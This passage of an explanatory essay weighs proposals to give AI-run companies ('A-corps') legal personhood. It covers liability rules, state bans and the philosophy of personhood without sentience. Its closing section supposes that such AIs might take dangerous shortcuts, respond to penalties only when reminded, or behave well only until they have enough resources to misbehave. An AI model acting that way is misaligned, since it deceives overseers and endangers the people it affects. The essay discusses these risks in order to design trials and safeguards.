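Owners could still be liable in some cases. Courts can already "pierce the veil" of a company, making its owners pay personally, if the owners gave it too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to develop such rules aggressively for A-corps. Owners who directed an A-corp's wrongdoing would also be liable, as would people who negligently created a harmful system. If this proved inadequate in practice, Arbel and colleagues would accept more liability for owners, even unlimited liability.

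A minimum capital requirement would address the problem more directly. With $20,000 at stake, the delivery A-corp would no longer gain from the shortcut on average, although a victim would still be $20,000 short of the $40,000 needed for full compensation. Arbel and colleagues don't suggest a minimum, but expect customers to avoid poorly funded A-corps in high-stakes transactions. Such caution wouldn't protect the owner of the greenhouses, who isn't a customer.

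Arbel and colleagues don't propose compulsory insurance, but legislators could require it, as they often do for cars. An insurer that could see the flight paths might charge an extra $2,000 a month for the shortcut, so even an A-corp with little money would avoid it. If the insurer couldn't tell which A-corps took shortcuts, it would have to charge them all the same premium, and the shortcut would be profitable again. Insurance would then compensate victims but do little to prevent accidents.

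### Could companies offload blame?

Many opponents of AI personhood worry that companies would use it to avoid responsibility. Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard gives the example of a company that blames a crash on the AI in its self-driving car, according to the Kiowa County Press article *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

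*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. Making an A-corp liable needn't release its developer or owner, but this depends on how legislators write the rules. If a developer could put a risky agent into an A-corp with $10,000 and avoid any further liability, Maynard's worry would be justified. Even if everyone remains liable in principle, a victim may have to sue several parties who blame one another.

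### Personhood without sentience

Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps should have legal standing because it would be useful, and their argument doesn't require the AIs inside them to be persons in any deeper sense. Other writers ask whether an AI system could qualify as a person because of its own capacities.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions, none of which explicitly requires experience:

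- **Agency:** the system adapts its behaviour robustly to achieve coherent goals in many environments.
- **Theory of mind:** it has beliefs about what others believe and want, and can use them to communicate.
- **Self-awareness:** it knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can reflect on its goals and change them.

Someone can know a fact that applies to them without realising that it does. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and then realises that he is the one leaving it. Similarly, an AI might know that certain systems should send their users regular updates without realising that it is one of those systems.

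In 2025 Ward found the evidence about language models mixed. Some models did better than people on certain tests of theory of mind, but their results depended heavily on how the tests were worded. Models could also predict some of their own behaviour. Ward knew of no test of whether a model could reflect on its goals and change them.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could have both of the "moral powers" described by the political philosopher John Rawls, even if it had no experiences. Rawls considered these powers sufficient for someone to count as a full and equal member of society. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and be moved to act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

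An obvious objection is that being moved by justice requires a desire, which some philosophers think must be felt. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens with very different philosophies could share, so it can't depend on a disputed theory of desire. They also argue that neither power needs experience for its role in fair cooperation.

They then consider making experience an extra requirement. If a system with both moral powers gained as much feeling as a shrimp has, it would go from having the standing of a chair to being a full member of society, which seems out of proportion to such a small change. Requiring as much feeling as a typical human has would avoid this, but could exclude people who feel pleasure and pain only faintly.

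The shrimp example is less decisive than it looks. When a status depends on two conditions, a small change that meets the second can make a large difference, as when a signature turns a draft into a binding contract. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would answer that a signature shows agreement, which is what contracts are for, whereas feeling adds nothing to a system's ability to cooperate fairly. The disagreement is therefore about what personhood is for. Someone who thinks personhood exists to protect beings whose lives can go well or badly for them will probably still require experience.

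Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have the two powers, or that future ones will unless developers deliberately build them in. They also doubt that anything could be a person for only a few minutes, so they don't consider a bare model a candidate for personhood. It would need additions such as memory and stable commitments.

Artificial persons could also be copied, so if every copy had a vote, someone could make a thousand copies overnight and outvote a small town. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively conclude that artificial persons would have valid claims on others, but not the same rights and duties as humans, partly because identity and survival work so differently for them.

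### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have legislated without waiting for these arguments to be resolved. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills against AI personhood or AI consciousness in twelve states between 2022 and 1 September 2026. Four states had enacted bans on personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the state had not enacted a ban by September. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

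The bans differ in ways that could matter to an A-corp. Utah's law stops government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI, and it defines personhood to include the rights and duties of persons other than individuals (Utah Legislature, 2024), so an AI cannot be given the standing of a company or of a human. An A-corp's supporters could argue that the legal person is the company, which humans own, and not the AI that runs it. Idaho's ban protects companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022 (*Idaho Legislation*), which leaves the position of a new kind of company less clear.

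FastDemocracy records that Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person". The law's sponsors were partly reacting to companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Yet Arbel and colleagues note that Tennessee also recognises organisations that govern themselves through software. An organisation can therefore have legal standing there even if it depends on a program for its decisions.

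Some bills also try to settle whether AI has experiences. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a proposal that would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them personhood. The declaration wouldn't justify the denial, because companies are legal persons even though they probably feel nothing. A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that they close the question of personhood permanently. But a ban could still discourage a state from testing A-corps on a small scale.

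### What a trial would have to show

In a trial, researchers could randomly assign similar low-stakes work, such as delivering parcels, to A-corps and to ordinary companies that use the same AI systems. The A-corps would have to hold enough money or insurance to cover the damage they might do.

The trial would first have to show that investigators could trace harm to the right A-corp and owner, even when someone tried to stop them. Suppose they traced 190 of 200 planted faults under normal conditions, but only 60 of 200 when a hired team disguised which AI was responsible. The register would then be useful for investigating honest mistakes, but not for catching criminals.

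Researchers would also have to show that penalties changed what the AIs did. They could double the penalty for some A-corps and count how often those A-corps took dangerous shortcuts. If shortcuts became rarer only when the AI's instructions mentioned the penalty, the A-corp would be responding to a reminder, and its owner could remove the deterrent by deleting a sentence. The effect should also extend to any new copies the A-corp created. If it didn't, the A-corp would not be the lasting unit that thick identity requires.

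Victims would need to recover at least as much of their losses from A-corps as from ordinary companies, and as quickly. Researchers should also compare how much the human owners of each spent on testing and monitoring. If A-corp owners spent less and their systems caused more harm, that would be evidence that limited liability had let them offload responsibility.

A small trial couldn't rule out that an AI would behave well only until it had enough resources to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could seize a dangerous A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have reasons to help stop it. A trial in which every A-corp was small wouldn't seriously test either safeguard, so a legislature that went ahead after a successful trial would have good reason to limit how much any one A-corp could own.
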